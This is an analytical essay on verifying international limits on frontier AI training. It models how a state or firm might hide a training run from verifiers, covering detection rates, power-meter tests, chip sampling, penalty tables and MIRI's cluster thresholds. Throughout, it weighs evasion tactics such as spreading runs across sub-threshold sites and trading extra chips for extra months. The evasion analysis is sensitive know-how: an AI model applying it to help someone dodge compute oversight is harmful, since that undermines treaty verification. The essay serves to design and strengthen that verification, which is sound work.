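The record suggests that leads in AI do not compound. OpenAI led for more than six months twice before the acceleration that METR measured, and lost the lead to Google both times. It led for another six months during that acceleration, and then Anthropic overtook it. But all these companies had their own AI assistants, so their leads may have been too small to compound. A covert project racing against states that had really stopped would have a much larger advantage, though its assistants would need some of the hidden run's chips.

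## Counting the added risk of being detected

A state with hidden chips, no rivals and no launch date loses little money or advantage if its training run takes four extra months, but a verifier gets four more months to find the run. The state can spend more to shorten the rest of the run, but it can't undo the risk that an engineer has already talked or a satellite has already passed overhead.

### A constant monthly risk

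The simplest model assumes that the verifier is equally likely to detect the run in every month. If λ is the monthly rate of detection and T is the length of the run in months, the exposure is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

Over a very short time dt, the run stays secret with probability 1 − λ × dt. Multiplying these probabilities over a run of length T gives e^(−λT), the chance that nobody detects it, so the chance of detection is P = 1 − e^(−λT). If λ is 5% a month, a four-month run has an 18% chance of being detected, an eight-month run 33% and a sixteen-month run 55%.

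The 5% is an assumption, so analysts can use it to compare options but not to predict how often real evaders would escape detection.

Waiting for better chips and methods also reduces exposure, but by less than it first appears. With a slowdown of s = 10, the reference run takes 40 months if it starts at once, and its exposure is 86%. An evader who waits 13 months first needs to train for only 8.6 months, which lowers exposure to 35% if the evader does nothing suspicious while waiting. If the evader has already hired a team that might talk, and that adds 3% a month during the wait, exposure rises to 56%.

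### Risks from people and risks from chips

Part of the monthly rate comes with any secret project, whatever its size, because someone on the team may inform on it or an intelligence service may intercept its messages. Another part grows with the number of chips, which need buildings, power and purchases. Let α be the rate for the project and β the rate for a cluster of 20,000 chips. A cluster n times as large then has

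λ = α + β × n

Suppose α is 3% a month and β is 2%, and hiding doubles the training compute the reference run needs (m = 2).

| Version of the reference run | Chips | Months | Monthly rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra compute | 20,000 | 4 | 5% | 18% |
| Twice the chips | 40,000 | 4 | 7% | 24% |
| Twice the time | 20,000 | 8 | 5% | 33% |

Both hidden versions use 160,000 chip-months, so the chips add the same amount to λT in each. The versions differ only in the project's own risk, which lasts four months longer in the slower one. In general, taking more time instead of using more chips adds α × (m − 1) × T to the exponent.

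An evader that can never resell the 20,000 extra chips pays $800 million to reduce its chance of being detected by about 8.5 percentage points. If it gains nothing else, the purchase makes sense only when detection would cost it more than about $9.4 billion. The AI Act's maximum fine for large developers of general-purpose models, 3% of turnover, reaches that amount only for a firm with turnover above $310 billion. A state that expects sanctions or an attack on its data centre might put the cost of detection much higher.

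### When buying chips is the greater risk

In the example, the longer run becomes the safer choice only if buying the extra chips carries a one-off detection risk of more than 11%. If that risk is 15%, the total risk of detection is 36% with the larger cluster and 33% with the longer run.

Large purchases attract investigators. Epoch AI reports that the US Department of Justice indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China. But it also cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion in AI chips within a few months. Neither figure shows how likely a particular purchase is to expose an evader, because nobody has a full count of unnoticed purchases.

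Building a site can carry a higher risk of detection than running it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a large underwater data centre could stay completely hidden while operating. A verifier would be much more likely to detect it during construction or maintenance, provided satellites were watching the shipyards and cable-laying vessels involved. An evader who already has such a site is past most of the risk, and a longer run mainly adds the risk of being detected during maintenance. If doubling the chips requires a second site, the evader has to take the construction risk again.

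The risk from adding chips may also grow unevenly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably detect ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, because these need large and unusual cooling equipment. One image classifier cited in the paper found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. Doubling a cluster of 6,000 chips would take it past that size, and so raise its risk of detection far more than the formula implies. The reference cluster, with 20,000 chips, is already past it, so the longer run becomes safer only if doubling the chips raises their monthly detection risk from 2% to more than 7%.

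These estimates assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the building. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten say a verifier can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They also estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have no traceable owner, which is enough for 50 reference clusters.

### What informants add

Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective whistleblower programmes would be, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If 100 people know about a run and each has a 0.03% chance of exposing it in a given month, the project's risk of exposure is about 3% a month. The risk is higher if the team is larger or its members doubt what they are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts some doubts of this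 kind, because people working on a secret run may fear the resulting AI themselves.

A verifier can raise the risk of detection fairly quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. Its proposals include asylum for informants and reporting channels that work under heavy state surveillance. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial intelligence on chip rentals and hiring, and sting operations against researchers willing to join a covert project.

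A developer may also risk detection before training begins. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed agreement that would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, so an informant could report a developer just for having an unregistered cluster.

### What a power meter detects in a day

Kimpson and colleagues examined how detection builds up over time at a data centre where the verifier has installed a power meter. They simulated 200 training runs for each of two ways of hiding. Each run was a continuous 24-hour power record, which they divided into 288 five-minute windows.

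For every window, their detector calculates a score for how closely the power follows a training-like rhythm. The test then finds p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without the hidden run that score at least as high. It converts p into a factor,

e = 1/(2√p)

and multiplies the factors together as the day goes on. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, one with p = 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one with p = 1 halves it. The test raises an alarm when the total first exceeds 1,000. Since no single window can contribute a factor above about 35, an alarm needs at least two windows.

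If the facility is compliant, the factors average 1, and the total has at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. This assumes the windows are independent. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the test raised three false alarms, or 0.15%, which is consistent with the 0.1% target.

The test flagged 68% of the runs that used one way of hiding within an hour, and all of them within six. The other way of hiding, which needs 93% more training compute, was harder to detect:

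| Time since the start | Runs flagged so far | Hourly detection rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 44% | 58% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 16% |
| 24 hours | 87% | 4% |

(The rates in the last column come from applying the exposure formula to the runs still hidden at the start of each period.)

If the rate had stayed at its first-hour level, the test would have flagged 97% of the runs within six hours and nearly all of them within a day. The rate fell because the test soon flagged the runs with a clear rhythm, and the remaining runs were harder to tell from ordinary use.

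Watching for longer wouldn't catch most of the remaining 13%. In 25 of the 26 runs that went undetected during the day, the factors showed no tendency to grow. A second day of the same readings would add no evidence, so the total would be no more likely to reach 1,000.

The meter therefore works more like a single strong check at the start of a run than like a monthly risk. Suppose it detects 87% of runs on the first day and none afterwards, while other sources add a 5% chance of detection each month. The total chance of detection is then 89% for a four-month run and 91% for an eight-month run. Doubling the time adds only two percentage points, compared with 15 when the verifier has no meter.

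All of these records are simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training power on published measurements, but they built the model of ordinary use themselves and haven't checked it against real facilities. They simulated one day, and a real data centre might produce false alarms that persist for weeks. The 87% is an average over runs with randomly chosen characteristics. An operator who knew in advance which runs escape detection would escape it more than 13% of the time.

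The rate at which informants expose secret projects probably also falls over time. Suppose half of all secret projects have a disloyal member and a detection rate of 10% a month, while the other half are completely loyal. The average rate starts at 5% and falls as the disloyal projects are exposed. The chance of exposure is then 16% after four months, 28% after eight and 40% after sixteen, compared with 18%, 33% and 55% at a constant 5% rate. The constant-rate formula therefore overstates the risk of a very long run if projects differ in ways the verifier can't see.

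### Inspecting a sample of chips

Early work on verification considered whether an evader could escape detection by using fewer chips for longer. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that AI chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the developer's records. They would need to find only one chip from a forbidden run to prove the violation.

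If a run uses a share b of all the chips and inspectors check n of them during the run, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − b)^n

The reference run uses 20,000 chips, 2% of a stock of one million, for four months. Inspectors have to check 114 chips in that time for a 90% chance of detecting it. If the evader used 10,000 chips for eight months instead, each check would be half as likely to find one of them, but inspectors would make twice as many checks, so the chance of detection would be 89.9%. Shavit found that even stretching a run to 100 times its original length reduced the verifier's chance of detecting it by less than 5%.

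That comparison holds the number of chip-months fixed, but hiding a run usually increases it. If the chip-months double and inspectors work at the same pace, they have a 99% chance of detecting the run, whether the evader used 40,000 chips for four months or 20,000 for eight. Random inspections therefore make extra time and extra chips equally risky, whereas informants add risk only when the run takes longer.

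Shavit estimated that a worldwide system could detect runs of about 10^25 operations with roughly 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit assumed a stock of ten million chips, so the work would roughly double with the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count. He also assumed that the verifier knows where every chip is and that every chip keeps reliable logs, but many older chips lack the necessary security features.

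Later proposals keep the sampling but rely less on the chips' own logs. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* samples records that the developer has to commit to in advance. A verifier still needs informants and intelligence, because sampling known chips can't reveal a data centre it doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that an evader would look for the weakest part of the system, so strong checks at declared sites don't compensate for weak ones elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the forbidden runs get smaller.

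### Detecting a run in time to stop it

Nuclear inspectors have long had to consider how soon they must detect a violation as well as how likely they are to detect it. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets timeliness goals for the longest acceptable delay between a diversion and its detection: one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the IAEA's target for detecting a significant diversion at about 90%, the same probability Shavit used for training runs.

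The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran applied a similar idea to a whole country. Its supporters judged it largely by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. US officials estimated that breakout time before the agreement was two to three months. The limits on centrifuges and stored uranium were meant to extend it to at least a year, long enough for other countries to notice and respond. Supporters therefore saw delay as useful even if Iran could eventually have made the uranium.

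For a training run, the corresponding rule is

detection time + decision time + response time < length of the run

A verifier needs some time to decide what to do about an alarm, because an alarm isn't proof. Kimpson and colleagues note that other work with a regular rhythm can also trigger their detector, so someone has to investigate before accusing the operator. The response can be quick at a monitored site, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors could cut the power from one point. It takes longer at a secret site whose location the informant doesn't know.

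Suppose the decision and the response together take three months. Detection then stops the run only if it happens at least three months before the end, so the probability of detecting the run in time to stop it is 1 − e^(−λ(T − 3)).

| Version of the reference run | Detected before it ends | Detected in time to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 chips for 4 months | 18% | 5% |
| 40,000 chips for 4 months | 24% | 7% |
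| 20,000 chips for 8 months | 33% | 22% |

Doubling the run's duration less than doubles total exposure but more than quadruples the chance of stopping the run. Extra chips barely change that chance, because the run still ends after four months. A verifier who wants to prevent training, not just punish it afterwards, therefore gains much more from delay than the exposure formula implies.

Inspections have to meet the same deadline. Shavit's standard schedule detects a run within 30 days of its end, soon enough to punish the evader but too late to stop the training. He suggests looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the forbidden size. By his figures, detecting a run at a quarter of that size takes about four times as many inspections.

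### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The computation needed for a given AI capability falls over time, whereas the amount of nuclear material needed for a weapon doesn't, so the IAEA's threshold stays at 8 kilograms of plutonium. If training methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, a model that needs 80,000 chip-months this year will need about 27,000 next year. Training it on 20,000 chips would then take six weeks instead of four months, and a three-month response that would just have been fast enough this year would be too slow.

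A verifier who discovers a uranium diversion late can still try to locate and remove the material. But a finished model is a file, which Shavit warns its owner can copy without detection and run on consumer hardware, so closing the data centre doesn't remove it. Late detection is still something of a threat, because snapshots stay on the chips after training and former staff can talk for years, but it deters only a developer that fears punishment more than it values the model.

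A partly trained model may also be useful already, whereas half the material needed for a bomb isn't enough to make one that works. Because prediction error falls more slowly as training continues, Shavit infers that failing to detect a run less than twice the permitted size may do limited harm. By the same reasoning, a half-trained model may not be far behind the finished one. At the rate of progress used earlier, halving the effective compute corresponds to losing about six months of progress, so the half-trained model might be only six months behind.

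If the evader can use the model at the halfway point, the verifier has to stop an eight-month run within four months. The decision and the response take three months, so the verifier has to detect the run in the first month. This lowers the probability of detecting it in time from 22% to 5%. For the four-month run, even detection on the first day would be too late.

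## Judging which penalty deters, and setting limits accordingly

A verifier has a better chance of stopping an eight-month run than a four-month run on twice the chips, but the evader decides which to attempt. To predict that choice, an analyst has to know what the evader is short of.

### The order of the calculation

The analyst first asks whether the evader can get more chips early enough to use them, whether a rival is working towards the same kind of model, and whether something will end the project on a known date. The answers determine whether the evader will absorb the penalty by using more chips or by taking more months.

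The analyst then multiplies the run's chip-months by s × m, only once. Dividing the result by the number of chips the evader can get gives the run's length in months, and dividing it by the months the evader can spare gives the number of chips it needs. If the run is longer than the optimal run length, the evader may do better to wait, and the analyst uses the finish-time formula instead of simple multiplication.

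The last step is to price money, lateness and exposure together:

W = V × A − K × P − M

A penalty deters if it makes W, the value of the project, negative. V is what the model would be worth if the evader had it today and no rival did, and A is the share of that value left after the run, according to the racing model. P is exposure, K is what the evader would lose if detected, and M is the extra money it spends because of the penalty. Estimating delay, exposure and extra spending separately would be misleading, because an evader can reduce one by increasing another, for example by buying chips to avoid a delay.

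### Four evaders and two penalties

The table applies this to the reference run. All four evaders already own 20,000 chips, so the table leaves out their price. V is $10 billion and K is $5 billion. The monthly risk of detection is 3% for the project plus 2% for every 20,000 chips. Each of the two racing firms has one rival, which is as fast as the firm would be if it weren't hiding. The firm that buys chips orders them early enough but can't sell them afterwards. One state expects inspectors to reach its site in month 12.

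Without any penalty, the project is worth $2.6 billion to a racing firm and $8.7 billion to a state with no rival. All amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Evader | Penalty | Run | Extra money | Cost of lateness | Cost of added exposure | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing firm that can buy chips | Twofold | 40,000 chips, 4 months | 0.82 | 0 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| Racing firm that can buy chips | Fourfold | 80,000 chips, 4 months | 2.47 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.7 |
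| Racing firm with a fixed stock | Twofold | 20,000 chips, 8 months | 0.02 | 2.29 | 0.74 | −0.4 |
| Racing firm with a fixed stock | Fourfold | 20,000 chips, 16 months | 0.07 | 3.38 | 1.85 | −2.7 |
| State with no active rival | Twofold | 20,000 chips, 8 months | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 7.6 |
| State with no active rival | Fourfold | 20,000 chips, 16 months | 0.07 | 1.09 | 1.85 | 5.7 |
| State with a deadline in month 12 | Twofold | 20,000 chips, 8 months | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 7.6 |
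| State with a deadline in month 12 | Fourfold | Doesn't finish | – | – | – | None |

(The penalty can be a slowdown, extra computation or a mixture. The table assumes that throughput rises in proportion to the number of chips and that every run starts at once.)

The firm that can buy chips finishes on time in both cases, and most of its loss is the price of the extra chips. Whether a fourfold penalty deters it therefore depends on what those chips are worth afterwards. If the firm could sell them at book value, its extra cost would fall from $2.47 billion to $0.23 billion, and the project would still be worth $1.5 billion.

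For the firm with a fixed stock, both kinds of penalty mean delay. A twofold penalty is enough to deter it, and three quarters of the damage comes from the rival. Waiting for better training methods hardly helps, since the fourfold run would finish at about 15 months instead of 16.

A twofold penalty costs the state with no rival $1.1 billion, about two thirds of which comes from the extra months in which someone could detect the run. Buying 20,000 more chips to finish in four months would cost almost exactly the same in total, so even a small chance that the purchase would reveal the run makes the longer run the better choice. Neither penalty comes close to deterring the state.

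The state with a deadline can do at most three times the reference run's work by month 12, so a penalty of 2.9 leaves most of its project's value intact, while a penalty of 3.1 ends the project. This holds only if the state can't get more chips and won't accept a weaker model. With about 6,700 extra chips, costing $270 million, it could finish the run in 12 months despite a fourfold penalty. It could also make the run a quarter smaller, which at recent rates of progress would put its model only about two and a half months behind the one it wanted.

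Both V and K are guesses, and the results for racing firms are sensitive to them, so the ranking of the evaders is more reliable than any single entry in the table. With K still at $5 billion, a twofold penalty deters the buyer if V is below $5.8 billion, the firm with a fixed stock if V is below about $13 billion, and the state with no rival if V is below $1.8 billion.

### Matching the rule to the evader

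If a verifier tracks chip sales well enough to block secret purchases, a firm that could have bought more chips is limited to the ones it has. Under a twofold penalty, its project then loses $0.4 billion instead of gaining $1.5 billion. Tracking has this effect even though it makes hiding no harder, because the firm can no longer buy extra chips to avoid a delay.

The chip industry is concentrated enough to make tracking chips practical. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They expect tracking to keep working as compute thresholds fall, since it follows each chip individually. But it does nothing about chips an evader already has, so it would hardly affect the state with no rival.

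Inspections affect that state more, because using its spare months for a longer run gives inspectors more time to catch it. Suppose inspectors visit each site at random, one visit is enough to recognise a forbidden run, and the run can be stopped only if the visit comes at least three months before it ends.

| Length of the run | Chance of stopping it with one visit a year on average | Visits a year for a 90% chance |
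|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8% | 28 |
| 8 months | 34% | 5.5 |
| 16 months | 66% | 2.1 |

Doubling the length of the run cuts the number of visits needed by a factor of five. The visits have to come at random times, because an owner who knows that inspectors come every January can start in February. A fixed schedule deters only runs that would last longer than the gap between visits.

Even 5.5 visits a year to every data centre above 10 megawatts would mean roughly 1,900 to 7,300 visits a year worldwide, based on an estimate of 335 to 1,325 such sites cited by Koopmanschap and Barten. By comparison, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Frequent inspection is therefore realistic only for a short list of sites, or where most checks rely on meters and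 chip logs.

Limits on computation can apply to speed or to a total. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set numerical limits, and two of these cap both the total computation of a training run and the speed of a cluster. *Keep the Future Human* sets these caps at 10^27 operations and 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster running at the speed limit would reach the total in nine and a half months. *A Narrow Path* sets the same total but a speed limit ten times lower, so the same run would take almost eight years. No developer would plan a run that long, so at a single site the speed limit constrains training well before the total does.

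A monthly limit alone would still favour a developer that can afford to wait. Suppose a rule lets each owner use 10,000 chip-months of unverified computing every month. The reference run with a twofold penalty needs 160,000 chip-months, so a state with no rival could finish it in 16 months without exceeding the allowance. An owner could also evade a limit on each run if stopping and restarting the same model reset the count. A cumulative limit of 80,000 unverified chip-months would stop the run halfway, however slowly the state went.

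The EU's AI Act already counts the cumulative computation used to train a model. Chip-months are a better unit for a verifier dealing with hidden runs, because they also capture ways of hiding a run that slow the chips without adding computation. The verifier can count chip-months only for chips it knows about.

Tracking sales is thus the most useful measure against firms in a race, while cumulative limits and random inspections matter more against patient states. Rahman rates countermeasures against training spread over many sites, using his judgement rather than measurements. He rates a chip registry with location checks as highly effective against private evaders but only moderately effective against states, and whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders but low in effectiveness against states. He rates none of the measures he considers as more than moderately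 effective against a state.

### A worked case: MIRI's cluster definition

MIRI's 2025 draft agreement set the registration limit at 16 H100s, so a developer could avoid registration by spreading a forbidden run over many sites, each below the limit. In April 2026 MIRI added a second test, which also requires registration of any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory limits the size of the model a site can train.

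According to MIRI, the change "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the evader to use five times as many sites. Rahman's study, which followed in May, gives the same fivefold increase in sites but estimates the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 operations.

The difference between a 50% and a 100% increase in hardware cost hardly matters for deterrence. Rahman estimates that the hardware for such a run would cost about $31 million under the old definition, so the new definition adds $15 million to $31 million. No state and few AI companies would give up a valuable project over that sum.

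The number of sites matters far more than the cost of the extra hardware. Each additional site makes exposure more likely because it needs equipment, power and people to install and maintain it. Suppose the smaller network had a 10% chance of exposure over the whole run, and each site is equally likely to give it away. With five times as many sites, the chance rises to 41%. If detection would cost the evader $5 billion, the added exposure raises its expected cost by about $1.5 billion, at least 50 times the cost of the extra hardware. MIRI's change would therefore deter mainly by increasing the risk of exposure, rather than by requiring more money or compute. It would do little in a country whose government protects the project from informants and inspectors.

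Rahman's conclusion that evasion is feasible also depends on how long the evader is willing to train. He allows 740 days, which he calculates with Sevilla and colleagues' formula for the optimal run length. After consulting the people who drafted the agreement, he assumed it would slow progress to 6% a year for chips, 50% for training methods and 3% for budgets. At today's rates, his calculation gives about four and a half months, less than Epoch AI's 8.6 months because it includes growing budgets.

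Rahman says that even a six-month run would exceed the relevant thresholds "by wide margins". His own totals support this for the lowest threshold but not for the higher ones, unless the evader spends much more:

| Hardware | Operations in 740 days | Operations in six months |
|---|---|---|
| $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^23 |
| $31 million | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| $441 million | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^24 |
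| $3.8 billion | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |

(The middle column is Rahman's, for the definition without the memory limit. The last column scales it down in proportion to time.)

The draft agreement prohibits runs above 10^24 operations. An evader with six months could pass that limit for somewhat more than $6 million, which is still cheap. Reaching the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 in six months would cost a little over $441 million, about 14 times the $31 million it would cost over two years. Even $3.8 billion would not reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, within six months. The cost rises so steeply because a network spread over more sites wastes more of its work.

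A verifier who can make long runs risky for the evader therefore gains more from doing so than from the memory limit. Cutting the available time from two years to six months multiplies the hardware cost of a 10^25 run by 14, while the memory limit multiplies it by only 1.5 to 2. A shorter run wouldn't necessarily make the evader safer, because using 14 times the hardware for a quarter of the time takes 3.5 times as many chip-months, spread over many more places. Weighing both effects, Rahman expects some evaders, including those training the most capable models, to still choose runs of up to two years.

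### How quickly limits wear out

A registration limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 today, is currently low. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the published version of MIRI's draft, warns that if methods keep improving by a factor of 3 a year, the cluster size that needs monitoring will shrink by the same factor. The limit would then have to fall to about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half years.

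If algorithmic efficiency improved by a factor of 60 a year, the highest estimate that *The Closing Window* cites, the limit would fall to a single chip in eight months. At the factor of 1.5 a year that Rahman assumes under an agreement, this would take almost seven years. How long a limit on chips remains useful therefore depends on restrictions on research.

A steady decline gives a verifier time to prepare, but a single invention may not. The published draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A comparable invention could cancel a fourfold penalty between one annual review and the next. The draft agreement lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately, for up to thirty days, if waiting would be dangerous.

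The decline also makes forbidden runs harder to detect. If methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, then in less than eight months a developer will need only 10,000 chips to match the four-month reference run, and that is about the fewest that satellites can reliably detect. A twofold compute penalty doubles the number of chips needed, which postpones that date by another eight months.

### Errors that spoil the judgement

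Some reports give a slowdown without the length of the original run. The analyst should then find that length, multiply it by the slowdown, and compare the result with the optimal run length and any deadline. A fourfold slowdown turns the 23 days of *EngGPT2*'s main training phase into three months, which few evaders would mind, but it turns the reference run into 16 months. An 8.6-month run would take 34 months if it started immediately, or about 20 if the evader first waited for better chips and methods.

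Another error is to count one overhead twice. Kimpson and colleagues measured 93% more computation for one way of hiding. On a fixed set of chips, that also means 93% more time. An analyst may treat the two figures as separate penalties and multiply them, which gives 14.9 months for the reference run instead of 7.7. A sign of this error is the same percentage appearing for both computation and time. To check, the analyst multiplies the chips by the months in the final estimate, which should equal s × m × N × T.

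Separate losses need to be multiplied together. Rahman first reduces a network's output to account for the work wasted by spreading it across sites, then reduces it again because small sites force the evader to train a model too small for the amount of data. The first reduction leaves the $3.8 billion network with the equivalent of 10^26 operations at one site. The second lowers that to 2 × 10^25, which is what a well-planned run would need to produce an equally good model. Applying only the first reduction would overstate the evader's effective compute by a factor of five.

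It is risky to apply results from small experiments to frontier runs without a margin for error. The 93% figure comes from a model with 30 million parameters. Rahman's simulator extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model training in parallel to models 10 to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, less than a twentieth of the AI Act's threshold.

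Such extrapolations can err in either direction. That largest run appeared after Rahman first built the simulator, and it did better than several of his cautious assumptions. But he also assumes that the evader never runs out of good training data, which helps the evader. For one kind of large network, a more pessimistic value for a single loss would cut the useful output by 49%.

The correction is to state the scale of the experiment beside the result, then test whether a plausible error would change the decision. It would for the racing firm with a fixed stock. In the table's example, that firm's project breaks even at a penalty of about 1.8, almost exactly what Kimpson and colleagues measured after retuning. If the true penalty at full scale were 1.5, the project would be worth about $0.8 billion, and the penalty would not deter the firm. The same error would not change the decision of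 the state with no rival, which goes ahead in either case.

Finally, algorithmic progress offsets a compute penalty over time, but a penalty stated without a date can look permanent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of how long this progress takes to halve the computation needed for a given level of performance: six, seven and a half, and eight months. At these rates, an evader who needs a fixed capability can offset a twofold penalty in six to eight months and a fourfold one in 12 to 16. After that, a hidden run needs no more computation than an open run did when the analyst estimated the penalty.

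An evader racing its rivals can't wait the penalty out in this way, because they use the same improved methods. If hiding still doubles its computation next year, it will still need twice as much as its rivals. The analyst should therefore record the date of each estimate and ask whether the evader wants a particular capability or a lead over others. An estimate for a particular capability needs revising at least every six months, while one for a lead needs revising when someone finds a way to hide with a smaller penalty or a better way to detect hiding.
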